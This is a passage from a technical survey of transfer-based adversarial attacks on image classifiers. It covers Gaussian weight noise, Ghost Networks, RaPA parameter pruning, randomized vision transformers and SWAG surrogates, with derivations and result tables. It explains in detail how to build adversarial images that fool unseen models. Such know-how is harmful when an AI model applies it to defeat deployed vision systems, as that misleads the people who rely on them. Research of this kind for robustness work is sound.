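J is a matrix with one row per pixel value and one column per weight. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient at pixel value i changes as weight j changes. For a 224 by 224 colour image and a ResNet-50, J has 150,528 rows and 25,557,032 columns. The attack doesn't need to compute J, because running the noisy network already produces the effect of Je.

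A fixed matrix times a Gaussian vector is again Gaussian. Its mean here is zero, and its covariance is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Je)(Je)^\top\big] = J\,\mathbb{E}[ee^\top]\,J^\top = \sigma^2 J J^\top$$

So the two kinds of noise give the attacker gradients from two different distributions:

$$\text{weight noise: } \mathcal{N}\big(g(w_0),\, \sigma^2 J J^\top\big), \qquad \text{gradient noise: } \mathcal{N}\big(g(w_0),\, s^2 I\big)$$

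where s is the standard deviation of the gradient noise. Both have the same mean, and only the covariance differs. With gradient noise, each pixel varies independently of all the others. With weight noise, two pixels vary together if the same weights affect the gradient at both. The network's architecture and its trained weights determine which pixels these are.

### A two-layer example

A small linear model shows what this structure looks like. Its first layer computes two features from four pixels: the sum of pixels 1 and 2, and the difference between pixels 3 and 4. Its second layer multiplies the features by 1 and 2 and adds the results to get a score. In matrix form the score is bᵀAx, with

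$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The gradient of the score with respect to the image is Aᵀb = (1, 1, 2, −2). The loss gradient is a negative multiple of this vector, so we can follow the effect of the noise using the score's gradient alone.

Noise (e₁, e₂) on the second layer changes the gradient to

$$A^\top(b + e) = (1 + e_1,\; 1 + e_1,\; 2 + e_2,\; -2 - e_2)$$

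Pixels 1 and 2 always change by the same amount, and pixels 3 and 4 by opposite amounts. J is Aᵀ in this case, and the covariance is

$$\sigma^2 A^\top A = \sigma^2 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every pixel's gradient has variance σ², the same as with independent gradient noise of standard deviation σ. But half of the independent noise's variance is in patterns such as "pixel 1 up, pixel 2 down", which change neither feature and so cannot affect the score, whatever the second layer is.

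Suppose the target has learned the same two features but multiplies them by −1 and 2. Its gradient is (−1, −1, 2, −2), so the surrogate has the wrong sign on the first two pixels. Weight noise corrects both signs when e₁ falls below −1, which happens in about 16% of draws if σ is 1. Independent gradient noise corrects both only when the noise on each pixel falls below −1, which happens in about 2.5% of draws. If the first feature were the sum of a hundred pixels, weight noise would still flip all their signs in about 16% of draws, but independent noise would almost never do so.

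Weight noise helps here because the surrogate and the target share features but use them differently. Adding noise to the second layer produces gradients that a plausible target could have.

Noise on the first layer has a different effect. If E is a noise matrix with the same shape as A, the gradient becomes Aᵀb + Eᵀb. The term Eᵀb adds independent noise with variance 5σ² at each pixel, which is the same unstructured noise that failed on the real network. A convolutional first layer would give a less extreme result, because it applies the same weights at many positions. Gubri and colleagues added noise to all layers at once, so their experiment does not show which layers produced the gain.

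Noise on the input image helped Li and colleagues, even though gradient noise failed, because they added it to the pixels before computing the gradient, so it passed through the network. To first order, it changes the gradient by Hn, where n is the pixel noise and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. The resulting gradient noise has covariance proportional to HHᵀ, so it too depends on the network.

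### What the first-order argument leaves out

The derivation identifies a difference between two kinds of noise, one of which works, but it does not prove that this difference explains why that kind works. To first order, weight noise does not change the average gradient, so an attacker who averaged the gradients of very many noisy copies before each step would be performing the ordinary attack.

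FGSM takes only one step, so noise cannot cancel over successive steps, but Li and colleagues found that averaging over noisy copies still raised its success rate by 13 points on ImageNet. This suggests that more is involved than cancellation across steps. With only a few copies, some structured noise would survive the averaging and might account for the gain. Alternatively, the noise may change the average gradient itself, through terms that the first-order expansion drops.

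The next term is easy to find by expanding the loss instead of its gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x, y, w_0 + e)\big] \approx L(x, y, w_0) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla_w^2 L(x, y, w_0)\big)$$

The trace adds up the curvature of the loss along every weight. Maximizing the expected loss therefore favors images with a high loss on the surrogate and an even higher average loss on networks with similar weights.

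This term is large enough to matter at the noise level used in *LGV*. Gubri and colleagues measured a Hessian trace of about 16,000 for the training loss of their ResNet-50. With σ = 0.005, the term adds about 0.2 to the expected loss on ordinary images. The increase could be quite different for an adversarial image, but the first-order approximation is clearly a simplification.

Gubri and colleagues plotted the loss around finished adversarial examples and found it slightly flatter for those crafted with weight noise. They conjecture that the loss surfaces of the surrogate and target are shifted relative to each other, so a broad peak on the surrogate is more likely than a narrow one to overlap with high loss on the target.

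### How much noise to add

With too little noise, all the copies have nearly the same gradient, and the attack overfits as before. With too much, the copies misclassify ordinary images, and their gradients are unrelated to the target's. In both sets of experiments, the success rate rises with σ and then falls. Gubri and colleagues found that only a narrow range of values helped.

A standard deviation of 0.005 sounds tiny, but it applies to more than 25 million weights. The squared length of the noise vector is a sum of p squares that average σ² each, so its typical length is

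$$\|e\| \approx \sigma\sqrt{p} = 0.005 \times \sqrt{25{,}557{,}032} \approx 25.3$$

With so many terms, nearly every draw has a length between 25.26 and 25.29. The noisy copies therefore lie on a thin shell around the trained network, and practically none lie close to it. Two independent draws are also almost perpendicular, so the copies are about 36 apart.

When Gubri and colleagues displaced the weights of an ordinary ResNet-50 by a distance of 100 along random directions, its average loss on unaltered images rose by 6.67. A classifier that gave all 1,000 ImageNet categories equal probability would have a loss of 6.9, so the network had lost almost everything it had learned. The table converts between σ and distance for a ResNet-50.

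| σ | Typical length of the noise | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 25.3 | Gubri and colleagues' choice for an ordinary ResNet-50 |
| 0.006 | 30.3 | Li and colleagues' choice in their later ImageNet experiments |
| 0.01 | 50.6 | Gubri and colleagues' choice for a flatter ResNet-50 |
| 0.02 | 101 | Roughly where an ordinary ResNet-50 is reduced to guessing |

The flatter network in the third row is an average of checkpoints from extra training. Its loss rose by only 0.40 over the same distance of 100, and its best σ was twice as large. A σ tuned on one surrogate may therefore be wrong for another with the same architecture.

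On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found the best transfer from an ordinary ResNet-18 at σ = 0.012. At a slightly lower σ of 0.009, the least accurate of 100 noisy copies classified 90.59% of test images correctly, compared with 91.68% for the network without noise. As on ImageNet, noise useful for transfer barely reduced accuracy.

Gubri and colleagues trained with a weight decay of 0.0001, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so the formula from the previous section gives a prior standard deviation of about 0.09 for each weight. The useful noise is roughly eighteen times narrower. Read as a crude posterior, it covers a small neighbourhood of one trained network, and a target trained from a different random start will almost certainly lie outside it. The method therefore relies on the gradients of nearby networks varying in some of the same ways as those of distant networks.

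An attacker who can't test on the target also has to tune σ on stand-in networks. Gubri and colleagues instead chose one value for all eight targets by measuring success on those same networks, though with separate images. Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result is likewise the best point on a curve for the six targets it reports. Still, the two groups used different targets and found similar values for ResNet-50, 0.005 and 0.006, which suggests that tuning on stand-ins would work reasonably well for a typical surrogate.

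### Why batch normalization needs a refresh

Noise in the weights shifts the activations, but a batch normalization layer still subtracts the stored average and divides by the stored standard deviation. Suppose an activation has a stored average of 2.0 and a stored standard deviation of 0.5, and the noise moves its true average to 2.3. The average activation should be normalized to 0 but is now normalized to 0.6, and the same offset of 0.6 is added for every image. The next layer receives this offset and adds its own, and a ResNet-50 has dozens of batch normalization layers.

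The network may then fail even though its new weights would work well with the right averages. The refresh replaces 2.0 with 2.3 and removes the constant offset, but it keeps the changes in how the activation responds to different images. Gubri and colleagues treat the mismatch as an experimental artefact that would hide the quality of the new weights if left uncorrected. So each time they changed the weights, they ran a forward pass over 10% of the training data, the same share they had used earlier for SWAG samples on ImageNet.

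Fifty noisy copies thus require the equivalent of five forward passes over the whole training set. An attacker can prepare the copies once and reuse them for every image. Refreshing again at each step for each image would be impractical, since 2,000 images and fifty steps would take 100,000 refreshes. Even preparing the copies in advance took enough computation that Gubri and colleagues tuned σ with only ten copies, which the attack cycled through.

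Adding noise requires only the trained network, while a refresh also requires a large set of suitable images, though not their labels. Li and colleagues describe their attack's settings in detail and don't mention a refresh. If they didn't use one, their gains show that weight noise can still help an attacker who has a downloaded network but no training data. Their experiments differ from those in *LGV* in too many other ways for a comparison to show how much a refresh adds.

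### Recent attacks that change the weights

Work from 2025 and 2026 still varies the surrogate during the attack, but mostly as one part of a larger procedure. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, fine-tune a ResNet-50 and make three noisy copies of it, which stay fixed throughout. Over three warm-up rounds, the attack uses the average loss on these copies to find a good starting perturbation. An ordinary ten-step attack on the surrogate then starts from that perturbation.

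They tested this component separately from the rest of their method, on twelve targets with an L-infinity budget of 0.03. The average success rate rose from 15.2% to 20.0%. Almost all of the gain came from ordinary convolutional targets, where the average rose from 22.2% to 30.8%; on three transformers it rose only from 8.0% to 8.4%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise, because the warm-up also includes a term that keeps the starting point close to a good attack on the original surrogate, and it adds about 18 gradient computations to the ordinary attack's ten.

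Other methods choose the weight change instead of drawing it at random. Adversarial weight tuning (Chen et al., 2025) adjusts the surrogate's weights using the adversarial examples generated so far. In Liu, Guo and Gao's tests on the same twelve targets, it raised the average success rate from 15.2% to 18.2%.

*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) updates the image to raise the loss while updating the surrogate's weights to lower it on both the altered image and the original. A single backward pass supplies both gradients. The weight updates train the surrogate to resist the current perturbation, so the attack has to find one that is harder to resist. The attack restores the original weights for each new batch, so the weight updates do not accumulate across batches.

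This procedure also finds a starting perturbation for a standard attack. It needs another model to evaluate the starting point, which can be the surrogate itself or a noisy Bayesian version of it in the style of Li and colleagues. The ImageNet experiments, however, used a separately trained Inception v3. The reported gain of 26.2% across ten targets therefore reflects the second architecture as well as the changing weights, so it provides little evidence about whether chosen weight changes work better than random ones.

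Like the earlier attacks, *RaPA* (2025) makes new random changes to the surrogate's weights at every step, but it removes weights instead of adding noise to them.

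## Dropping, rescaling or pruning parts of the network at random

Instead of adding Gaussian noise to a surrogate, an attacker can randomly switch off some of its units (the individual numbers a layer computes), rescale some of its connections, or delete some of its weights. The attack loop is otherwise the same.

### Ghost Networks

In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2018) introduced two ways to alter a network at random. They call each altered copy a ghost network because the attacker never trains or stores it.

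The first change uses dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero. If x_l stands for the activations entering layer l, the ghost network's layer receives

$$\frac{r_l \odot x_l}{1-\Lambda}, \qquad r_l \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(1-\Lambda)$$

Each entry of the dropout mask r_l is 0 with probability Λ and 1 otherwise, and dividing by 1 − Λ keeps the average activation the same. Li, Bai and colleagues insert dropout in every block of the network. In preliminary tests, switching on only a network's existing dropout layers did not improve transfer.

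The second change suits residual networks such as ResNet-50, whose layers come in blocks. A skip connection adds each block's input, unchanged, to the result of the block's own computation F. A ghost network multiplies that input by a random factor first:

$$x_{l+1} = \lambda_l x_l + F(x_l, W_l), \qquad \lambda_l \sim U[1-\Lambda,\, 1+\Lambda]$$

For ResNet-50, Λ is 0.22, so the factors lie between 0.78 and 1.22. Li, Bai and colleagues chose Λ for each network so that accuracy fell by about 10%. Deeper networks needed smaller values, 0.16 for ResNet-101 and 0.12 for ResNet-152, because the factors multiply along the chain of skip connections. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, and the product of its 16 factors has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.54. The standard deviation is 0.57 for the 33 blocks of ResNet-101 and 0.52 for the 50 blocks of ResNet-152, so the same loss of accuracy corresponds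 to nearly the same variation in the product.

The attack uses a new ghost network at each step. The table gives average success rates, in percent, over unseen networks for ten steps with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Three of the unseen networks had been trained on adversarial examples as a defense. The ResNet-50 ghosts use skip scaling and the Inception v3 ghosts use dropout.

| Surrogate at each step | Gradients per step | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
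|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1 | 16.3 | 5.3 |
| The same ghost every time | 1 | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| A new ghost | 1 | 23.4 | 6.3 |
| The same ten ghosts | 10 | 28.8 | 6.3 |
| Ten new ghosts | 10 | 35.9 | 12.3 |

A single ghost is a worse surrogate than the original network, so the gain comes from the variety among ghosts. Skip scaling added 7 points without extra computation, while dropout added only 1. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* argues on theoretical grounds that both help by reducing interactions between changed pixels, which it links to poor transfer.

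Li, Bai and colleagues also compared ghosts with separately trained networks. Attacks using thirty ghosts of one ResNet-50, three per step, had an average success rate of 38.3%, compared with 33.6% for attacks using three independently trained ResNet-50s, which also need three gradients per step. Using ghosts of all three networks raised the rate to 41.1%.

Later tests by other groups gave conflicting results. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), a re-implementation of skip scaling on ResNet-50 raised targeted success from 74.9% to 85.9% on DenseNet-121, from 62.8% to 80.7% on VGG-16, and from 10.9% to 24.9% on Inception v3. But in *RaPA*, adding Ghost Networks to a targeted attack that randomly resizes the image lowered its average success over 16 targets from 42.0% to 29.7%. Both groups scaled the skip connections of a ResNet-50,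 so the result seems to depend on the implementation, the targets or the rest of the attack.

### In what sense dropout is Bayesian

Dropout acts on activations, but in a fully connected layer it is equivalent to changing weights. Setting unit j to zero has the same effect as setting column j of the next layer's weight matrix to zero. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, therefore treat dropout as drawing weights from a distribution q:

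$$W_i = M_i \,\mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

M_i holds the stored weights of layer i, and p_i is the probability of keeping a unit. Variational inference would choose the stored weights that bring q as close as possible to the posterior. With ω for all the weights together, this means minimizing

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim q}\big[\log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big)$$

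where X and Y are the training inputs and labels, and KL measures how far q is from the prior. Drawing one random mask per training image turns the first term into the ordinary training loss with dropout. The second term reduces, approximately, to weight decay. Anyone who trains a network with weight decay, and with dropout before every weight layer, is therefore already fitting q. Leaving dropout on afterwards draws samples from the fitted q, a procedure known as Monte Carlo dropout.

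This argument does not cover ghost networks. Li, Bai and colleagues add their masks to a network that was trained without them, so q was never fitted to the posterior. Convolutional layers are a further complication because they use the same weights at every position in the image. Zeroing one activation at one position therefore does not correspond to any change in those weights.

The Bayesian reading is also open to dispute for networks trained with dropout. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) point out that the approximate posterior q consists of a finite number of points. In a regression with ten weights, dropout allowed 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the model. None was the true model, so q gave the true model zero probability. Whatever the data, the points are always the stored weights and copies with some of those weights set to zero. The user also sets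 the dropout rate by hand, so the data do not determine the spread of q either.

Giving the truth zero probability matters less to an attacker, since any finite ensemble also gives the target's exact weights zero probability. The inputs on which the sampled networks disagree matter more. The earlier discussion of gradient cancellation suggested that good surrogates would agree on real images and differ away from them. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted small networks to points on a curve, leaving a gap in the data. Two standard Bayesian methods became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while Monte Carlo dropout was about equally uncertain everywhere. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts brought the pattern closer to the Bayesian one. These were regressions with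 one or two inputs, so they are only weak evidence about image classifiers.

### RaPA and the parameters an attack relies on

RaPA, short for Random Parameter Pruning Attack, deletes individual parameters. Su, Li and colleagues developed it after finding that adversarial examples depend on very few of the surrogate's parameters. They scored the importance of parameter θ_i as

$$I(\theta_i) = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_i^2}\,\theta_i^2$$

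which indicates how much the loss on an adversarial example would change without that parameter. To save computation, they approximated this score by the square of θ_i ∂L/∂θ_i. They then deleted either the top or the bottom 0.5% of a ResNet-50's parameters and checked whether each example still produced the attacker's chosen label on that network. The table gives targeted success rates in percent.

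| Attack | Full network | Without bottom 0.5% | Without top 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 98.2 | 98.2 | 16.0 |
| Clean Feature Mixup (mixes in features of clean images) | 98.0 | 98.0 | 51.3 |
| RaPA | 98.2 | 98.0 | 64.5 |

Su and colleagues note that deleting the most important parameters quickly degrades the network, and this damage may explain some of the drop.

At each step, RaPA averages the gradients of five variants of the surrogate, each with a fresh random mask. The mask deletes each parameter in the linear and normalization layers with probability p, which is 0.05 for ResNet-50 and 0.01 for a vision transformer. ResNet-50 has only one linear layer, so nearly all of its masks fall on batch normalization, where every channel has a trained scale and shift. Deleting a channel's scale makes its output constant, which is close to switching the channel off. Masking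 only the batch normalization layers gave an average success rate of 72.1% over 16 targets, compared with 65.1% for masking only the convolutions and 72.4% for the standard version.

Su and colleagues explain the gain with a second-order expansion of the expected loss over masks M:

$$\mathbb{E}_M\big[L(M \odot \theta)\big] \approx L(\theta) + \frac{p(1-p)}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_i^2}\,\theta_i^2$$

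They interpret the sum as a penalty that evens out importance across parameters. However, their derivation omits a first-order term, −pΣθ_i ∂L/∂θ_i, which arises because deleting parameters with probability p changes each one by −pθ_i on average. For small p, this term is of the same order in p as the one they keep. Dividing the surviving parameters by 1 − p, as dropout does, would remove it.

The sum also penalizes total importance rather than unevenness. As evidence that importance is spread evenly, Su and colleagues report the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all values are equal and approaches 1 when a few dominate. Averaged over layers, it was 0.08 for RaPA, 0.19 for Clean Feature Mixup and 0.32 for random resizing and padding. But they computed it from the exponentials of the importance scores. Scores of 0.001 and 0.1 then become 1.001 and 1.105, which are almost equal although one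 score is a hundred times the other. A low coefficient may therefore mean that all the scores are small.

Deleting the most important parameters at each step lowered the attack's success rate from 42.0% to 38.9% when the top 0.001% were removed, and to 0.2% when the top 1% were removed. If reliance on a few parameters were the whole problem, deleting them should have raised the success rate. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to damage to the surrogate. They also describe RaPA as an ensemble of varied but still useful models. This explanation fits the results and doesn't depend on how evenly importance is spread across the parameters.

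### RaPA's targeted results

Su and colleagues gave every attack the same number of gradients per step, ran each for up to 1,000 steps and limited perturbations to an L-infinity norm of 16/255. The table compares RaPA's average targeted success rate, in percent, with that of the best other attack in each test. The transformer group contains five vision transformers and CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. The convolutional group includes the surrogate if it is convolutional.

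| Surrogate | Targets | Best other attack | RaPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10 convolutional | 86.5 | 89.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 6 transformers | 33.3 | 45.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 10 convolutional | 75.6 | 86.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6 transformers | 22.8 | 40.3 |
| Vision transformer | 10 convolutional | 40.1 | 51.2 |

RaPA also gained the most from extra computation. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, its average success rate rose by 15.9% when the attack went from 300 steps with one gradient each to 500 steps with five each, about eight times as many gradients.

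RaPA's advantage over Clean Feature Mixup shrinks when the attacker has several surrogate networks. On the six transformer targets, RaPA led by 12.8 points with one surrogate but by only 2.6 points with an ensemble of five architectures. In untargeted attacks, Clean Feature Mixup succeeded 98.2% of the time and RaPA did about as well, so those tests could not show which was better.

### Randomized vision transformers

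A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. In each block, several attention heads determine how much every token draws on the others, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token separately. Attacks from 2025 randomize all of these parts.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, found that dropping whole attention blocks helped only slightly, because it discards too much information. They instead multiply the entries of some attention maps by random factors, which range from −24 to 26 for the transformer ViT-B, and apply softmax again. They argue that this pushes entries towards 0 or 1, so that little gradient flows back through the map and the attack overfits less. But a row of the map typically has 197 entries that sum to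 1, or about 0.005 each on average. Even a factor of 26 raises an average entry only to 0.13, so the second softmax will make many rows nearly uniform instead, which also weakens the gradient. Together with a non-random step that smooths the tokens over time, the method beat the best earlier changes to the surrogate by up to 7.0% on average.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, set random attention scores to zero, shuffle attention patterns between heads, add tokens from the unaltered image, and average several dropout versions of the feed-forward network. With a ViT-B/16 surrogate, the full method had an average success rate of 85.0% on seven other networks, compared with 47.9% for I-FGSM with momentum. Part of this gain comes from extra tokens that are trained, rather than random, and make the surrogate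 harder to fool. In a separate test that counted the surrogate among the targets, those tokens alone raised the average success rate from 54.1% to as much as 69.8%.

*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts with four transformers and makes three random versions of each. One drops attention heads, one rescales attention scores, and one mixes the feed-forward output with a shuffled copy of itself. These versions raised the average success rate from 70.5% to 93.4% on transformers and from 48.1% to 78.8% on mostly convolutional targets, but required six times as much computation during the attack.

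Some of these changes are weight changes in disguise:

| Random change | Weights or activations |
|---|---|
| Dropout in Ghost Networks | Activations |
| Skip scaling in Ghost Networks | Activations, equivalent to changing a fixed connection weight of 1 |
| Parameter deletion in RaPA | Weights |
| Dropping or rescaling attention scores | Activations |
| Shuffling attention patterns between heads | Activations, equivalent to swapping the weights that produce those patterns |
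| Dropping whole heads | Activations, equivalent to deleting the weights that carry their output |
| Dropout in the feed-forward network | Activations, equivalent to deleting weights if all tokens share one mask |
| Mixing feed-forward outputs | Activations |

Attention scores depend on the image, so no fixed setting of the weights reproduces the effect of randomly rescaling those scores. The argument for sampling from a weight posterior therefore does not apply to an attack that rescales attention scores at random, even if the attack transfers well.

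### Differences from Gaussian weight noise

Isotropic Gaussian noise changes every weight by a similar amount. Deletion sets the weights it removes to zero, so the largest ones change most. Skip scaling varies only 16 numbers in a ResNet-50, compared with more than 25 million for Gaussian noise, so to first order the image gradient can vary in at most 16 independent directions.

In the two-layer example from the previous section, Gaussian noise sometimes corrected the sign of a feature that the target used in the opposite way. Dropping the feature can only remove its influence, and multiplying it by a factor between 0.78 and 1.22 can only change its strength, so neither can correct the sign. In a deep network, however, a pixel affects the output along many paths, so removing some of them can reverse the sign of its total effect.

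Gaussian noise at its most useful strength barely reduces accuracy, whereas Li, Bai and colleagues accepted an accuracy loss of about 10% in their ghost networks. They found that the ghost networks' predictions differed from each other at least as much as those of independently trained networks, but some of that difference must come from the ghost networks' extra mistakes. With RaPA, a higher deletion probability makes the variants more diverse but less accurate, and transfer was best at a probability of 0.05. Transformers tolerate much larger changes. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy stayed nearly stable when they randomly dropped half of the tokens or attention weights.

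Ghost Networks and RaPA, like plain Gaussian noise, need no training, but an attacker still has to choose how strongly to alter the network. Cao and colleagues choose the strength without access to the target, by testing each altered transformer's adversarial examples on the other three surrogates. That search took almost three times as much computation as their attack on 1,000 images, though the attacker needs to run it only once.

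## Fitting a Gaussian over weights from training checkpoints

An attacker who adds isotropic noise to a network has to guess, with one value for all the weights, how far they can move before the network stops working. The attacker can instead measure this by continuing to train at a constant learning rate after the network has learned its task, because the weights then keep moving around a low-loss region. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov et al., 2019) introduced SWAG, which records these movements and fits a Gaussian to them.

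SWAG was designed to estimate how uncertain a network's predictions are, and researchers still use it for that. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025), for example, describes SWAG as a way to estimate uncertainty in models of how atoms interact. A transfer attack can draw surrogate models from the fitted Gaussian.

### The algorithm

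1. Start from a trained network and continue training it at a constant learning rate.
2. Save the weights θᵢ at regular intervals, for example once per epoch, until there are T checkpoints.
3. Average the checkpoints to get the mean of the Gaussian, θ_SWA. (SWA stands for stochastic weight averaging, an earlier method that stops at this step.)
4. For each weight, subtract the square of its average from the average of its squares. This gives the weight's variance.
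5. For each of the last K checkpoints, store its deviation from the average so far as one column of a matrix D.

In symbols, with squares taken weight by weight, steps 3 to 5 give

$$\theta_{SWA} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\theta_i, \qquad \Sigma_{diag} = \mathrm{diag}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\theta_i^2 - \theta_{SWA}^2\Big), \qquad \Sigma_{low} = \frac{1}{K-1}DD^\top$$

Σ_diag describes how much each weight varies on its own. Σ_low also describes which weights vary together, but only along combinations of the K stored deviations, so its rank is at most K. A full covariance matrix for a ResNet-50 would have about 650 trillion entries, while SWAG with K = 20 stores only 22 vectors the size of the network (the average, the average of the squares and 20 deviations), which take about 2.2 gigabytes.

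To draw a weight sample, the attacker computes

$$\tilde\theta = \theta_{SWA} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\Sigma_{diag}^{1/2}\,z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,D z_2, \qquad z_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_p), \quad z_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_K)$$

The vector z₁ holds one random number per weight and moves each weight independently. The vector z₂ holds one random number per stored deviation and adds a random mixture of those deviations. The samples have covariance ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low). Both matrices include each weight's variance, so the factor of ½ keeps it from being counted twice. Maddox and colleagues tried other scales on a CIFAR-100 network, and ½ worked best over several repetitions.

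### A two-weight example

Suppose a model has two weights, and training passes through the checkpoints (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8) and (0.8, 2.2). Their average is (1, 2). The squares of the first weight average 1.027, so its variance is 1.027 − 1² = 0.027. The second weight has the same variance. Whenever one weight rises, the other falls by the same amount, so their correlation is −1.

A diagonal covariance keeps the two variances and discards the correlation. The low-rank part restores some of it. The average so far is (1.0, 2.0) after the first checkpoint, (1.1, 1.9) after the second and (1.0, 2.0) after the third, so the deviations are (0, 0), (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.2, 0.2). With K = 3,

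$$\Sigma_{low} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.025 & -0.025 \\ -0.025 & 0.025 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(\Sigma_{diag} + \Sigma_{low}) \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.026 & -0.0125 \\ -0.0125 & 0.026 \end{pmatrix}$$

The correlation in the fitted Gaussian is about −0.48, so even full SWAG roughly halves the correlation between the weights, because its diagonal part treats them as independent.

To see why the correlation can matter, suppose the loss is

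$$L(w_1, w_2) = (w_1 + w_2 - 3)^2 + 0.05\,(w_1 - w_2 + 1)^2$$

The loss is zero at (1, 2). It rises steeply when the sum of the weights changes and slowly when only their difference changes. All three checkpoints have a sum of exactly 3.

| Source of the weights | Correlation | Standard deviation of the sum | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three checkpoints | −1 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Gaussian with the diagonal covariance only | 0 | 0.23 | 0.056 |
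| Gaussian with the full SWAG covariance | −0.48 | 0.16 | 0.031 |

Samples from the diagonal Gaussian have about ten times the loss of the checkpoints, and those from the full SWAG Gaussian have about six times. In a real network, samples with too high a loss would make poor surrogates, as copies with too much isotropic noise do.

### How closely the fit follows the posterior

Checkpoints can vary most in the flat directions of the loss, even though the gradients are largest in the steep ones. Maddox and colleagues tested this on a loss of the same shape as the one above, centred on zero. When they added equal random noise to the gradient in all directions, the weights spread out mainly along the flat direction, in the shape of the correct Gaussian. In real training, the gradient noise differs between directions, so the checkpoints are not guaranteed to match the correct Gaussian.

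Maddox and colleagues also examined a 164-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100. Along the main directions of the SWAG covariance, the loss rose more slowly where the fitted variance was larger, as it should if the Gaussian follows the posterior. The diagonal version had almost no variance in these directions. This relationship between loss and variance supports the fit only within the few directions that training explored. In random directions, they expect SWAG to underestimate the variance.

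The theory that motivated SWAG fits deep networks poorly. Mandt and colleagues' result, which Gubri and colleagues also rely on, predicts the learning rate at which the spread of the weights best matches the posterior. For the networks Maddox and colleagues tested, the predicted rate was about ten times too large to be practical. The theory also assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl around the trained weights, but in Maddox and colleagues' trained network the curvature ranged from 3,580 to −272, so the loss curved downward in some directions.

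The low-rank part of the covariance often improves uncertainty estimates. On ImageNet, adding it to the diagonal covariance reduced the average gap between a ResNet-152's confidence and its accuracy from 5.7% to 2.8%, while accuracy hardly changed (78.96% to 79.08%). But for the 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, the gap grew from 2.4% to 5.9%.

### Settings used for attacks

Gubri and colleagues used the full version of SWAG, with rank 20. On ImageNet, they took a ResNet-50 already trained for 130 epochs and trained it for 10 more, about 8% extra, at a learning rate of 0.001. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 160 epochs and then collected checkpoints over another 140 at a learning rate of 0.01. They drew at most 50 samples, one for each step of their attack. Each sample takes little computation apart from its batch-norm refresh. On CIFAR-10, the benefit of additional samples became erratic after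 about 17, which they attribute to the samples being too similar.

Li and colleagues combined SWAG with fine-tuning and added isotropic noise to the fitted covariance:

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\theta_{SWA},\; \Sigma_{SWAG} + \sigma^2 I\big)$$

The two sources of noise are independent, so their covariances add. The isotropic term gives every weight some variance, including weights that barely moved between checkpoints. With σ = 0.002, the isotropic noise vector in a ResNet-50 has a typical length of about 10, less than half the length that worked best for plain noise in *LGV*. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues also multiplied the fitted covariance by 1.5.

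They used only the diagonal part of the SWAG covariance because adding the low-rank part made little difference to the success rate, though they give no figures for this comparison. If transfer depended on an accurate posterior, including the correlations between weights should have helped, as it often did for uncertainty estimates. The added isotropic noise and the fine-tuning, which makes the network less sensitive to weight changes, may each have hidden some of the benefit.

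Some of the 4-point gain that Li and colleagues reported from SWAG on CIFAR-10 may come from changes other than the covariance. In the SWAG version, they also fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.001, centred the Gaussian on averaged weights, and reduced the isotropic noise from σ = 0.009 to 0.002.

### Sampling around averaged weights and inside their subspace

Experiments in *LGV* separate the effect of the centre from the effect of the directions. Gubri and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 10 more epochs at a high learning rate of 0.05 and saved 40 checkpoints, which also work as an attack in their own right. They averaged the checkpoints and compared several ways of varying the weights around that average:

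- **Isotropic noise** has a standard deviation of 0.01.
- **Subspace noise** adds a random mixture of the 40 checkpoints' deviations from their average, as the low-rank part of SWAG does.
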